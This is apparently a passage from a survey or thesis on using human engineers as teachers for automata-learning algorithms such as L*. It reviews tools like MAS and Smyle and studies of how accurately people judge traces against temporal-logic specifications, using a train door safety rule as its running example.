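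The time and effort each answer takes are harder to simulate. Shah and colleagues treat every label in a session as equally demanding, regardless of the trace's length or how many traces the teacher has already labelled. A tired person may take longer over the hundredth label than the first, or answer faster and less carefully.

Simulated errors also tend to be too simple. An experiment can flip answers at random, but a person who misreads "stop" as "the train has come to rest" will be wrong about every trace where the difference matters.

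Roy and Huang's learner would not detect even a single wrong label. Before each question, the hypothesis and its rival are both consistent with every earlier label, and after the answer one of them still is. The learner therefore never encounters a contradiction, even when a wrong label eliminates the target. With a 5% error rate, 16 labels are all correct only about 44% of the time. Only the final check could reveal the mistake, and the same person has to label the traces in that check too. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with human users to future work.

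The biggest difference between simulated and human teachers may be that a simulated teacher's target is fixed before the first question. This is likely to matter more with distinguishing traces, because the last candidates left often differ only in unusual cases that a person has never thought about. Suppose the remaining question about the train is whether a second stop command to a standing train is a fault. A simulated teacher looks up the answer in its target, but a person has to decide on the spot, and might decide differently if the question came after a trace in which a repeated command had caused a crash.

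## Tools in which engineers answered the queries

Several research groups have built tools in which an engineer answers the learner's questions. The target exists only in the engineer's head. The tools were meant for software design, so they learn how a system should behave, not only what it must never do. They also have features that a simulated teacher never needs, such as a way to take back an answer.

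### A designer who describes one object

Mäkinen and Systä's tool MAS (Minimally Adequate Synthesizer) turns sequence diagrams into a statechart. A sequence diagram shows the parts of a system as vertical lines and the messages between them as arrows, ordered from top to bottom. The designer draws a few typical scenarios and picks one part, such as the control unit of an alarm clock. In *Minimally Adequate Teacher Designs Software*, Mäkinen and Systä (2000) convert each scenario into a string of pairs for that part. Each pair consists of a message the part sends, which counts as its action, and the message it receives next. For the control unit, one such pair is "show current time, set new alarm time". MAS runs L* over these pairs, and the designer answers both kinds of query.

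L* alone would ask too many membership queries to be useful in design work, so MAS answers most of them itself. It relies on three rules about statecharts:

- Every complete trace ends with an end marker, so MAS rejects any trace without one.
- Each state has a single action. If two traces begin the same way, the object must do the same thing next in both.
- Some transitions have no label, and the object takes them as soon as it has finished its action. If a state has one of these, no other transition may leave it.

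MAS also stores all accepted traces in a tree. To answer a query from L* about a trace, MAS follows the trace through the tree as far as it can. If the whole trace is there, the answer is yes. If the trace leaves the tree at an action, the answer is no, because the second rule makes the trace impossible. MAS consults the designer only if the trace leaves the tree at a received message, because an object may receive different messages in the same state.

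In the alarm clock example, the designer supplies one scenario, in which somebody sets the alarm, the clock buzzes and the person turns it off. The observation table grows to 104 entries, but the designer has to answer only three questions from MAS. She accepts a trace in which the clock just shows the time and another in which the alarm is set but has not yet gone off. She rejects a trace in which the clock buzzes although nobody has set the alarm, and then approves the first statechart that MAS proposes.

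Mäkinen and Systä also describe a second run, in which L* adds a different column to its table and never queries the trace in which the clock buzzes unprompted. The first statechart permits that trace, so the designer has to notice the error and supply the trace as a counterexample. A minor detail of the algorithm, such as which column it adds, can therefore determine whether a person only has to label a dangerous trace or has to think of it.

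Another example, the bank's side of a cash machine, needs no membership questions. The designer supplies two traces, rejects the resulting statechart and adds two more traces, one for a wrong password and one for an invalid account. MAS then proposes a statechart that she accepts. The four traces come from a UML manual, so the designer knew exactly which cases were missing. Both this and the alarm clock are worked examples with an imaginary designer, not sessions with users.

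The low counts depend on MAS's rule that a state has only one action, which doesn't suit safety automata. A train standing with its doors closed may either start or open them, but no state in MAS could allow both commands. The designer could model the commands as received messages instead, but the tree would then settle fewer questions and she would have to answer more.

The target isn't prefix-closed either, because MAS rejects every trace that stops before the end marker. We could turn a finished statechart into a safety automaton by accepting every prefix of an accepted trace. But this automaton would forbid everything the designer had left out, whether it was dangerous or she hadn't planned for it.

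### Forbidding a pattern and taking back an answer

When a question contains something that can never happen, the designer can mark that part of the trace as forbidden. MAS stores the marked part in a second tree and rejects every later trace that contains it. The designer can also click two states in a proposed statechart to forbid every path from the first to the second.

This is convenient, but users can easily forbid too much. In a diagram of the door rule, someone might click "moving" and then "stopped, doors open" to forbid opening the doors on a moving train. That would also rule out "start, stop, open", so the doors could never open again after the first start.

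Taking back an answer is harder to support, because MAS may already have drawn conclusions from it. Mäkinen and Systä therefore attach to each node of the tree a list of the table entries that MAS deduced from it. When the designer withdraws a trace, MAS deletes it and recomputes the listed entries. Some keep their verdict because another accepted trace supports it, but for others MAS has to ask the designer again. If an event occurred only in the withdrawn trace, MAS also removes every row and column that contains it. The table may then no longer be closed or consistent, so L* continues from there. The designer keeps the answers that don't depend on the one she withdrew.

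The engineer still has to notice the mistake. MAS can report an answer that breaks the rules of the notation or contradicts a stored trace, but it enters any other wrong answer in the table as if it were correct.

The version from 2000 doesn't accept "I don't know". Mäkinen and Systä thought this answer might be useful very early in a design, but left it out because it would have made the algorithm considerably more complicated. *Implemeting a Component-Based Tool for Interactive Synthesis of UML Statechart Diagrams* (Koskinen, Mäkinen and Systä, 2002) describes a version that also accepts "Maybe" (a weak yes), "Hardly" (a weak no) and "Later". A separate window lists the weak answers, and the designer can revise them with a click. For a safety rule, it seems better to count "Maybe" as a weak no, because a weak yes leans towards permitting a trace the person has doubts about.

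The later version also makes the questions easier to read. It draws each one as a sequence diagram with only two participants, the object and everything else, and colours the parts the designer has already accepted. She then only has to judge whether those parts can follow one another.

Koskinen and colleagues considered switching to Rivest and Schapire's version of L*, which needs fewer membership queries in the worst case. They weren't sure it would help, because the remaining queries might be the ones MAS cannot answer by itself. With this version, the next hypothesis may also misclassify the designer's latest counterexample, which would confuse her. They suggest that the tool could keep reusing the counterexample, without showing her the new hypotheses, until one classifies it correctly.

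Koskinen and colleagues connected MAS to two existing design tools, Rational Rose and the Nokia Research Center's TED. They concede that they had little experience using MAS and that nobody had tried it on a large real application.

### Classifying charts of a whole system

A designer who uses MAS sees only one object at a time. She could approve one statechart for a train's door controller and another for its engine controller, and the two together might still start the train with its doors open. *Replaying Play In and Play Out* (Bollig, Katoen and colleagues, 2007) presented Smyle (Synthesizing Models by Learning from Examples), a tool that learns the whole system at once.

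Smyle presents the engineer with message sequence charts, which look much like sequence diagrams, and the engineer classifies each one as wanted or unwanted. A chart fixes the order of events within each part of the system, but not always between parts, because other events can happen while a message is in transit. One chart can therefore represent many traces, and an assistant inside the tool applies the engineer's answer to all of them. The assistant also rejects any trace that no chart could represent, such as one in which a message arrives before it is sent.

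Bollig and colleagues tried Smyle on four communication protocols:

| Protocol | Initial charts | States in the result | Membership queries | Questions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation between agents | 6 | 9 | 9,675 | 65 |
| Continuous update | 4 | 8 | 5,235 | 43 |
| Part of USB 1.1 | 4 | 9 | 1,373 | 12 |
| Variant of the alternating bit protocol | 5 | 15 | 19,276 | 105 |

In every case, fewer than 1% of the queries reached the user. This spares the user work, but many of the rest were about sequences that make no sense, which no sensible tool would show to a person anyway. The last column is more useful. At twenty seconds a question, the user would work for between 4 and 35 minutes, though charts with several participants may take more than twenty seconds each to read. Bollig and colleagues mention no outside users and don't count wrong answers.

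### Patterns that answer questions in advance

Three years later, *SMA* (Bollig, Katoen and colleagues, 2010) presented a development method built around Smyle. A designer and a client collect a few charts from the written requirements and then answer Smyle's questions together. When they notice that they keep rejecting charts for the same reason, they can state it as a pattern by marking it on a chart or writing a logical formula. Smyle then rejects every chart that lacks a required pattern or contains an unwanted one, and asks the two people about the rest.

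The tool can therefore use patterns to answer "no" for the engineers, but not "yes". This seems sensible for safety rules, because a mistaken pattern might make the tool reject a harmless chart but can't make it accept a dangerous one.

The worked example is the alternating bit protocol, which sends data over an unreliable channel. The producer keeps sending 0 until the consumer acknowledges it, then keeps sending 1 until the next acknowledgement, and so on. Bollig and colleagues began with four charts and classified another 44 before Smyle produced a model. When they tried the model out, it could not send 1 a second time while the first acknowledgement was still on its way. They added a chart of the missing behaviour, and Smyle generated further queries.

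They then introduced two patterns, requiring every exchange to end with an acknowledgement and forbidding two acknowledgements in a row. Smyle reached the right model after 55 questions in total. It would have needed 70 without the patterns, and only 12 with three more obvious patterns from the start. Getting down to 12 relies on hindsight, because people often recognise an obvious pattern only after rejecting several charts that break it.

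The formulas can be wrong too. The two printed formulas describe charts that obey the rules, but the engineer marks them as unwanted in the text. Taken literally, this would make Smyle reject the charts that end properly. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but a client who doesn't read logic could not have caught it, so marking the pattern on a chart seems safer than writing a formula.

These labels also differ from those for a safety rule. A chart that stops just before an acknowledgement is unwanted, but adding the acknowledgement makes it wanted. An assistant that treated every extension of an unwanted chart as unwanted would therefore make mistakes.

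### The climate control of a car

Bollig and colleagues also used the method in a project with a Bavarian car manufacturer. When a car's climate control fails, an on-board service has to diagnose the fault, inform the driver, contact the manufacturer's server from the next petrol station, and install an update or report the faulty part. The system has five participants, including the driver. A member of the client's project team discussed the requirements with the designer throughout.

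Without patterns, Smyle initially asked almost 400 questions. Bollig and colleagues then added patterns to the tool, and ten of them reduced the number to below 70. They report finding a model in less than an afternoon that met the customer's requirements exactly. The customer liked not having to invent scenarios, and Smyle's questions covered unusual cases she had not considered, but finding the initial charts was sometimes difficult.

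The drop from 400 to 70 questions is probably larger than a new client would see. By the time the patterns were available, the participants had spent a long session on the same system and knew which kinds of chart recurred. Writing ten patterns also takes time, which the question count doesn't include. A fair comparison would need a second team that used patterns from the start.

Bollig and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't necessarily require highly experienced staff. But in this project, the client had one of the method's developers sitting next to her, so it is hard to say how she would have managed alone.

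### Trying out the finished model

Once a model is consistent with all the classified charts, Smyle opens a simulator. The designer and the client trigger events one after another and watch the chart grow. If the model does something unwanted, or can't do something they expect, they submit that chart as a counterexample and learning resumes. This makes the equivalence query easier to answer because they judge one run at a time instead of reading an automaton, but they have to choose the runs themselves.

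In the protocol example, Bollig and colleagues found a missing behaviour with the simulator because they expected that behaviour to work. Unwanted behaviour, such as the train departing with open doors in the second hypothesis, is harder to find this way. It would help if the simulator listed every event the model permits next. The user would then only have to notice "start" in the list after "open".

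After the simulation, an analysis program searches the model for general faults of distributed systems, such as one part being able to send messages faster than another can receive them, or two parts being able to make conflicting choices about what happens next. In the protocol example, it found that no fixed channel capacity would be enough, so a practical version would need a scheduler. The analysis doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the faults beforehand, but it uses no information about the system's purpose, so it could not discover that a train's doors should stay closed.

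Neither check is designed to find wrong classifications. Bollig and colleagues point out that classifications of different charts can never contradict each other, since each chart describes a single run without branches or loops. Some model therefore always fits the answers, but engineers' mistakes never show up as contradictions. If the engineers notice a mistake themselves, they can reclassify the chart, and Smyle learns a new model from the stored answers.

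A wrong answer can also affect more than the model. Bollig and colleagues propose reusing the classified charts as tests for the finished software, and suggest that the model could be part of a legal contract. They assume that people classify charts correctly. If the client accepts a dangerous chart by mistake, the programmers may later have to ensure that their software can do what the chart shows.

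### Later tools

The interactive framework from Budapest, which Barcsa-Szabó and colleagues presented at a doctoral symposium in February 2021, gives the engineer more ways to answer. It learns Mealy machines, automata that produce an output after every input. To answer a query about what should happen at some point in a trace, the engineer can name the output, supply a whole valid or invalid trace, draw a sequence diagram, or write a formula in temporal logic. In the traffic light example, she could list the full cycle of colours as a trace, or cover every cycle at once with a formula for the rule that green follows red whenever the light switches.

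Requirements in so many forms can easily contradict each other. The framework handles a conflict only when it interferes with building the model, and then prompts the engineer to remove one of the requirements. This saves computation, but other contradictions can remain in the list unnoticed.

As with MAS, the engineer approves each component separately, and Barcsa-Szabó and colleagues acknowledge that correct components don't guarantee a correct system. They want to add an automatic check of the combined model. Their only example is the traffic light, in which the engineer is imagined, and they don't report the number of questions.

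*Human in the Loop* (2017), a workshop paper, proposes an interactive version of a state-merging algorithm, a relative of the methods behind QSM. The learner draws the current automaton after every step so that an expert can guide the process. The method is meant for reverse-engineering existing systems, such as communication protocols, from recorded data. The expert therefore helps to interpret evidence about the system and doesn't decide which traces ought to be acceptable.

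A successor to Smyle could reuse much of the software. Smyle runs on LearnLib, an open library of learning algorithms, and *LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025) shows how to set up a learning process based on requirements with the current version. For robots and other learned agents, recent systems such as L\*LM and CEDAR instead use a language model to label the traces.

### Who answered and who checked

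The table below lists the sessions and examples for the three tools in which an engineer answered the queries. All three were designed to produce a fuller model of behaviour than a safety specification.

| Tool and task | Who answered | Questions about single traces or charts | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, alarm clock (first run) | Imagined designer | 3 | Designer's approval |
| MAS, cash machine | Imagined designer | 0 | Designer's approval |
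| Smyle, four protocols | No outside user mentioned | 12 to 105 | None reported |
| Smyle, alternating bit protocol | The researchers | 55 | Simulation, analysis and a published model |
| Smyle, climate control | Designer and client | Almost 400, later under 70 | Simulation, analysis and the client's approval |
| Budapest framework, traffic light | Imagined engineer | Not counted | None reported |

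Only the result of the worked example for Smyle was compared with an independent model, and it matched. But the researchers already knew the published protocol, so they were in much the same position as a simulated teacher. The climate control project is the only session with a real client, and nobody had an independent model to compare its result with.

The project shows that two people can answer several hundred questions about a realistic system and end up with a model they are happy with, but it doesn't show how many of their answers were right. If each answer had a 1% chance of being a slip, there would be about a 50% chance that all 70 were correct, and only about a 2% chance that all 400 were. Working in pairs probably catches some slips, but not a misunderstanding that the client and the designer share.

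None of the groups compared their tool with drawing the model by hand. A designer and a client might produce a good state machine by discussing the system for an afternoon, without any learner. A comparison would show how long they take and which cases they miss.

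## Experiments on how well people judge traces and read specifications

Researchers can count people's wrong answers in an experiment because they choose the rule and know the right answer to every question. Nobody could do this for the client in the climate control project. Most of the relevant experiments tested people on temporal logic formulas, but the best-known failure of membership queries involved pictures of digits.

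### Blurred digits and odd traces

In 1992, Lang and Baum asked people to label images for a digit recogniser, using a learning algorithm that Baum had designed for neural networks. They had earlier tested it with a simulated teacher, a target network that classified every input. Learning by asking questions looked attractive because ordinary training had stalled at about 90% accuracy on the larger networks after 150 hours of computing. The attempt with human teachers failed because people couldn't reliably label blurry images that fell between a 5 and a 7. Angluin and colleagues add that this is normal, since psychologists have found that people are quite inconsistent about the exact boundary of a concept.

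The learner asked about blurs because it constructed its own questions, and the most informative questions lie near the boundary between two classes. Freund, Seung and colleagues call this way of asking the constructive paradigm. L* also constructs its questions, and many look odd. Of the 27 traces a person labels for the train's door rule, 18 contain a command that changes nothing, such as a second stop or a close when the doors are already closed. These 18 include all four unsafe traces, for example "start, close, open".

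But an odd trace has a right answer, unlike a blur halfway between two digits. In "start, close, open", the close command does nothing, so the doors open on a moving train. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out event by event, so odd traces probably cause delays and slips more often than they cause guesses.

Some traces are more like the blurs, such as the one in which an alarm signal arrives without anyone pressing the button. Vague limits are another problem. If the doors must open "soon" after a stop and the alphabet contains a clock tick, L* would have to find an exact limit, even though people may disagree about whether four ticks are too many and the same person may change their answer from day to day.

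### Judging one trace against a formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses the same operators as LTLf but describes infinite traces. Participants decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula, described a formula in English, and wrote a formula for an English sentence. The traces showed which of three lights were on at each of five steps, with the last step repeating forever. In a later round, a locomotive's engine, door and headlight replaced the lights.

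Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, ran five more surveys with similar questions, three of them mainly about finite traces. The first three rows below come from the 2022 paper and the others from the follow-up:

| Participants | Wrong about a trace | Wrong description of a formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students of applied logic | at least 12% | 23% | 47% |
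| 29 researchers who knew LTL | at least 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students of applied logic, thinking aloud | at least 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a symposium on finite-trace logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students of embedded systems, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
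| 24 students of embedded systems, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The first three trace figures are minimums because they include only errors that fitted a known misconception.

Every group did best on single traces and worst on writing formulas. This supports the case for membership queries, but the comparison favors the trace questions because someone who guesses gets half of these yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the formulas. An error rate of 27% on trace questions is more than half the 50% expected from guessing.

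These questions are also a rough substitute for membership queries. The participants applied somebody else's formula, so some of their errors came from the notation. A person teaching L* applies their own rule and doesn't need notation, but that rule may be less definite than a formula.

If the error rates carried over and errors were independent, a person would label all 27 of the train's traces correctly about 58% of the time at an error rate of 2%, 10% of the time at 8%, and once in 400 attempts at 20%. The 5% error rate usually assumed in such calculations is therefore plausible for well-prepared people but optimistic for beginners.

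However, it is doubtful that people's errors are independent. In the 2022 paper, Greenman and colleagues matched 82 of the 728 answers about traces to a misconception, and 40 of these came from the belief that "x until y" is satisfied even if y never happens. Repeating the question would not correct such an error. In a safety rule, this reading would usually be the intended one, since "the doors stay closed until the train stops" isn't broken by a train that never stops. In *Eventually, Understanding*, slides about a tutor for LTL, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give an example of another misreading of "until". Some people think that x must become false when y becomes true, which would mean the doors have to open the moment the train stops.

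### Approving a whole specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave people a task much closer to an equivalence query. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical measurements to temporal logic. The 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win for blue, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet the specification. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for each correct answer.

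Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

Participants approved valid specifications more often than not, but they did the same with invalid ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who reviewed the second train hypothesis this way would imagine an ordinary journey, see that the automaton permits it, and approve.

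The task was easier than an equivalence query in two respects. Participants only had to check whether everything the specification permitted was acceptable, which is Angluin's subset query, and not whether it forbade other winning plans. They also never had to produce a losing plan as a counterexample. But a formula full of numerical limits may be harder to read than a small automaton, so we can't infer from the 45% how often people would approve a wrong automaton.

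Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who knew the field were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This makes it risky to rely on an engineer's confidence when she approves a hypothesis.

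Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers about traces from the 2022 study and found signs of the same bias. Participants found it harder to recognise that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one. If this also happens with membership queries, people will mistake unsafe traces for safe ones at a higher rate than their overall error rate.

Siu and colleagues summarise older studies of computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification mentioned familiar things, the participants tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. This habit is harmless in a membership query, where we want the person's knowledge of real doors and trains. In an equivalence query, it could lead them to think the automaton has a state for open doors when it doesn't.

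Practice might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* using active learning, here meaning a teaching method in which people work through the material themselves. The title suggests that the task remained difficult.

All of these experiments used written specifications or decision trees, and none tested how well people read a state machine. A diagram like the one for the train may be easier to follow, but we can't assume that it is, because Siu and colleagues' alternative formats failed.

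### How many labels fit into an hour

None of these studies timed trace labels separately, but their session times allow a rough estimate. At the symposium, ten of the 24 respondents finished 15 questions of mixed types within 15 minutes, averaging at most a minute per question. The 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud had 25 minutes for 19 questions, or about 79 seconds each. The 57 students took a median of 93 minutes for 19 questions, nearly five minutes each, but this included idle time and written explanations.

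Trace questions are probably faster than this, because the researchers considered them the least demanding type and a person who teaches L* doesn't have to read a formula. So 60 seconds per question seems cautious and 20 seconds optimistic, and I would plan on 30. In a one-hour session, we should allow ten minutes for instructions and practice and five for a break, which leaves 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, for questions.

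Asking about each trace twice, and a third time if the answers differ, takes an average of 2 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.1 labels per trace at a slip rate of 5%. The query budget is then:

| Seconds per label | Labels in 45 minutes | Traces, if the learner repeats questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 135 | 64 |
| 30 | 90 | 43 |
| 60 | 45 | 21 |

So a person can realistically label about 90 traces in a session, or about 40 with repetition. The train's 27 questions fit into one session even with repetition. The 360 questions for the rule with ten states and twenty events would take four sessions without repetition and nine with it. The 508 random tests for the train's final hypothesis would take six sessions without repetition.

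As a rough comparison, participants in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) supervised 64 attempts by a robot to pick up and place objects, and corrected it when necessary. Giving ninety short labels seems like a similar amount of work, though watching a robot is different from reading traces.

The budget assumes that people work as quickly and accurately at the end of the session as at the beginning. Fatigue could make this too optimistic. Greenman and colleagues encouraged the 57 students to take breaks between parts of the survey but didn't report how errors changed over the session.

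The evidence on agreement is also indirect. For the 2022 paper, two researchers independently sorted wrong formulas by type of misconception. On a final test of 28 formulas, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This followed eight rounds of sorting and discussion and 18 significant revisions to their written criteria. If experts need this much preparation to agree, two people who label traces from an unwritten rule will probably disagree quite often. Discussing a few disputed traces first could show whether they have the same rule in mind.

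The experiments on temporal logic had no comparison task, so it remains unclear whether people compare two traces more accurately than they judge one.

### Changing what the person sees

The simplest way to avoid odd questions is to ask only about feasible traces, as Roy and Huang did in their simulated environments. Their learner needed fewer labels in those environments, but the target formulas were also different, so feasibility may not explain all of the reduction. Their teacher was simulated too, so the results can't show whether people make fewer mistakes on feasible traces.

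In the train example, leaving out every trace with a redundant command would cut the questions from 27 to nine, all about sequences that a driver would recognise. However, the learner would have no data on what happens after a second stop or start. If a faulty controller could send such commands, the monitor would need a default response, and blocking them would be safer.

Showing traces as pictures may also help. In the 2022 study, the 57 students saw each trace as a row of letters in brackets, and this notation clearly confused 13 of them. Greenman and colleagues then switched to images connected by arrows. Among the 11 students who saw images, 14% of answers about traces still fitted a known misconception, compared with 12% among the 57. This suggests that pictures mainly prevent misreadings and don't correct misunderstandings, though the groups were different and one was very small.

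Other tools illustrate what a whole specification means. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples to show what a formula means and can plot or animate them. Its developers found it useful for correcting their own formulas, but this is weaker evidence than a controlled test. An example generator also has to choose examples that reveal errors. An animation of an ordinary journey would make the second train hypothesis look correct, while "open, start" would immediately show that it is wrong.

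*Visual Execution and Validation of Finite-State Machines and Pushdown Automata* (2025) presents a teaching tool for programmers that displays a machine's execution. Students also write and test an invariant for each state, which is a condition that must hold whenever the machine is in that state. Such invariants could make an equivalence query easier to answer. Suppose a reviewer gives the initial state of the second train hypothesis the invariant "the train is standing and its doors are closed". After "open", the hypothesis is still in that state but the doors are open, so the invariant fails and the reviewer can tell that a state is missing.

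Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, to reduce the effect of a tendency to say "yes". They haven't tested this. It would work only if the correct specification were among the choices, which a learner can't guarantee.

### Marking the first bad event

When a trace is unsafe, the person can also mark the event at which it first breaks the rule. Because the set of safe traces is prefix-closed, one mark labels every prefix of the trace and every extension of the prefix that ends with the marked event.

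For example, the trace "start, stop, open, start, close, stop" first becomes unsafe at the second start. If the person marks that event, the learner can label all seven beginnings of the trace, counting the empty trace and the whole one. The first four are safe and the last three are unsafe. The learner can also label every other trace that begins with "start, stop, open, start" as unsafe. If the person had only said "unsafe", the learner would know that the whole trace and its extensions are unsafe, but not which shorter beginnings are. It would need up to three more questions to find the event by binary search. For an unsafe trace of n events, a mark saves up to log₂ n questions, rounded up, which is four when n is ten.

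Marking the wrong event can do more harm than mislabeling the whole trace. Someone might mark "close" in this example because they picture the doors closing on a passenger. The learner would then record "start, stop, open, start" as safe and could let the train leave with its doors open. If they mark an event that comes too early, the learner forbids something harmless. Revealing the trace one event at a time, and letting the person stop it as soon as the rule is broken, may help by keeping later events from distracting them.

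People do something similar when they correct a robot as it moves. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), 15 university students taught a simulated drone and a robot arm to avoid collisions by pressing keys to show which way the machine should change its movement. A trial counted as failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the student gave up. These corrections indicate when a movement needs to change, but people may make them well before anything forbidden happens, so they don't directly test how well people mark the first bad event.

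### What an experiment with human teachers would measure

None of these researchers had people act as the teacher for L* while it learned a safety automaton. An experiment could first teach participants a rule, such as the door rule, and check with a short quiz that they understood it. Each participant would then answer L*'s membership and equivalence queries, and the researchers would know the correct answer to each one.

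The researchers should count errors on safe and unsafe traces separately, because 23 of the train's 27 questions have the answer "safe". A person who always says "safe" would have an overall error rate of only 15% but teach the learner nothing about danger. The researchers should also record the time for each label, repeat some questions later in the session, and compare answers between participants. For the equivalence queries, they should count how many people approve the second hypothesis and how many of those who reject it can give a valid counterexample.

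With 40 participants, the experiment would collect 1,080 membership answers. If 5% were wrong and the errors were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. Only 160 answers would concern unsafe traces, where errors matter most, so the margin for those would be 3.4 points. Each participant would judge the second hypothesis only once, so if half approved it, the margin would be about 15 points. Errors by the same person are likely to be related, which would widen the margins for membership answers.

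A second group could draw the automaton by hand or state the rule in words, to test whether answering questions produces a better specification in the same amount of time. Testing people on rules of their own would also be worthwhile. The researchers could not then score each answer as right or wrong, but a week later they could show participants traces on which their earlier answers disagree with the learned automaton and ask what they had meant.
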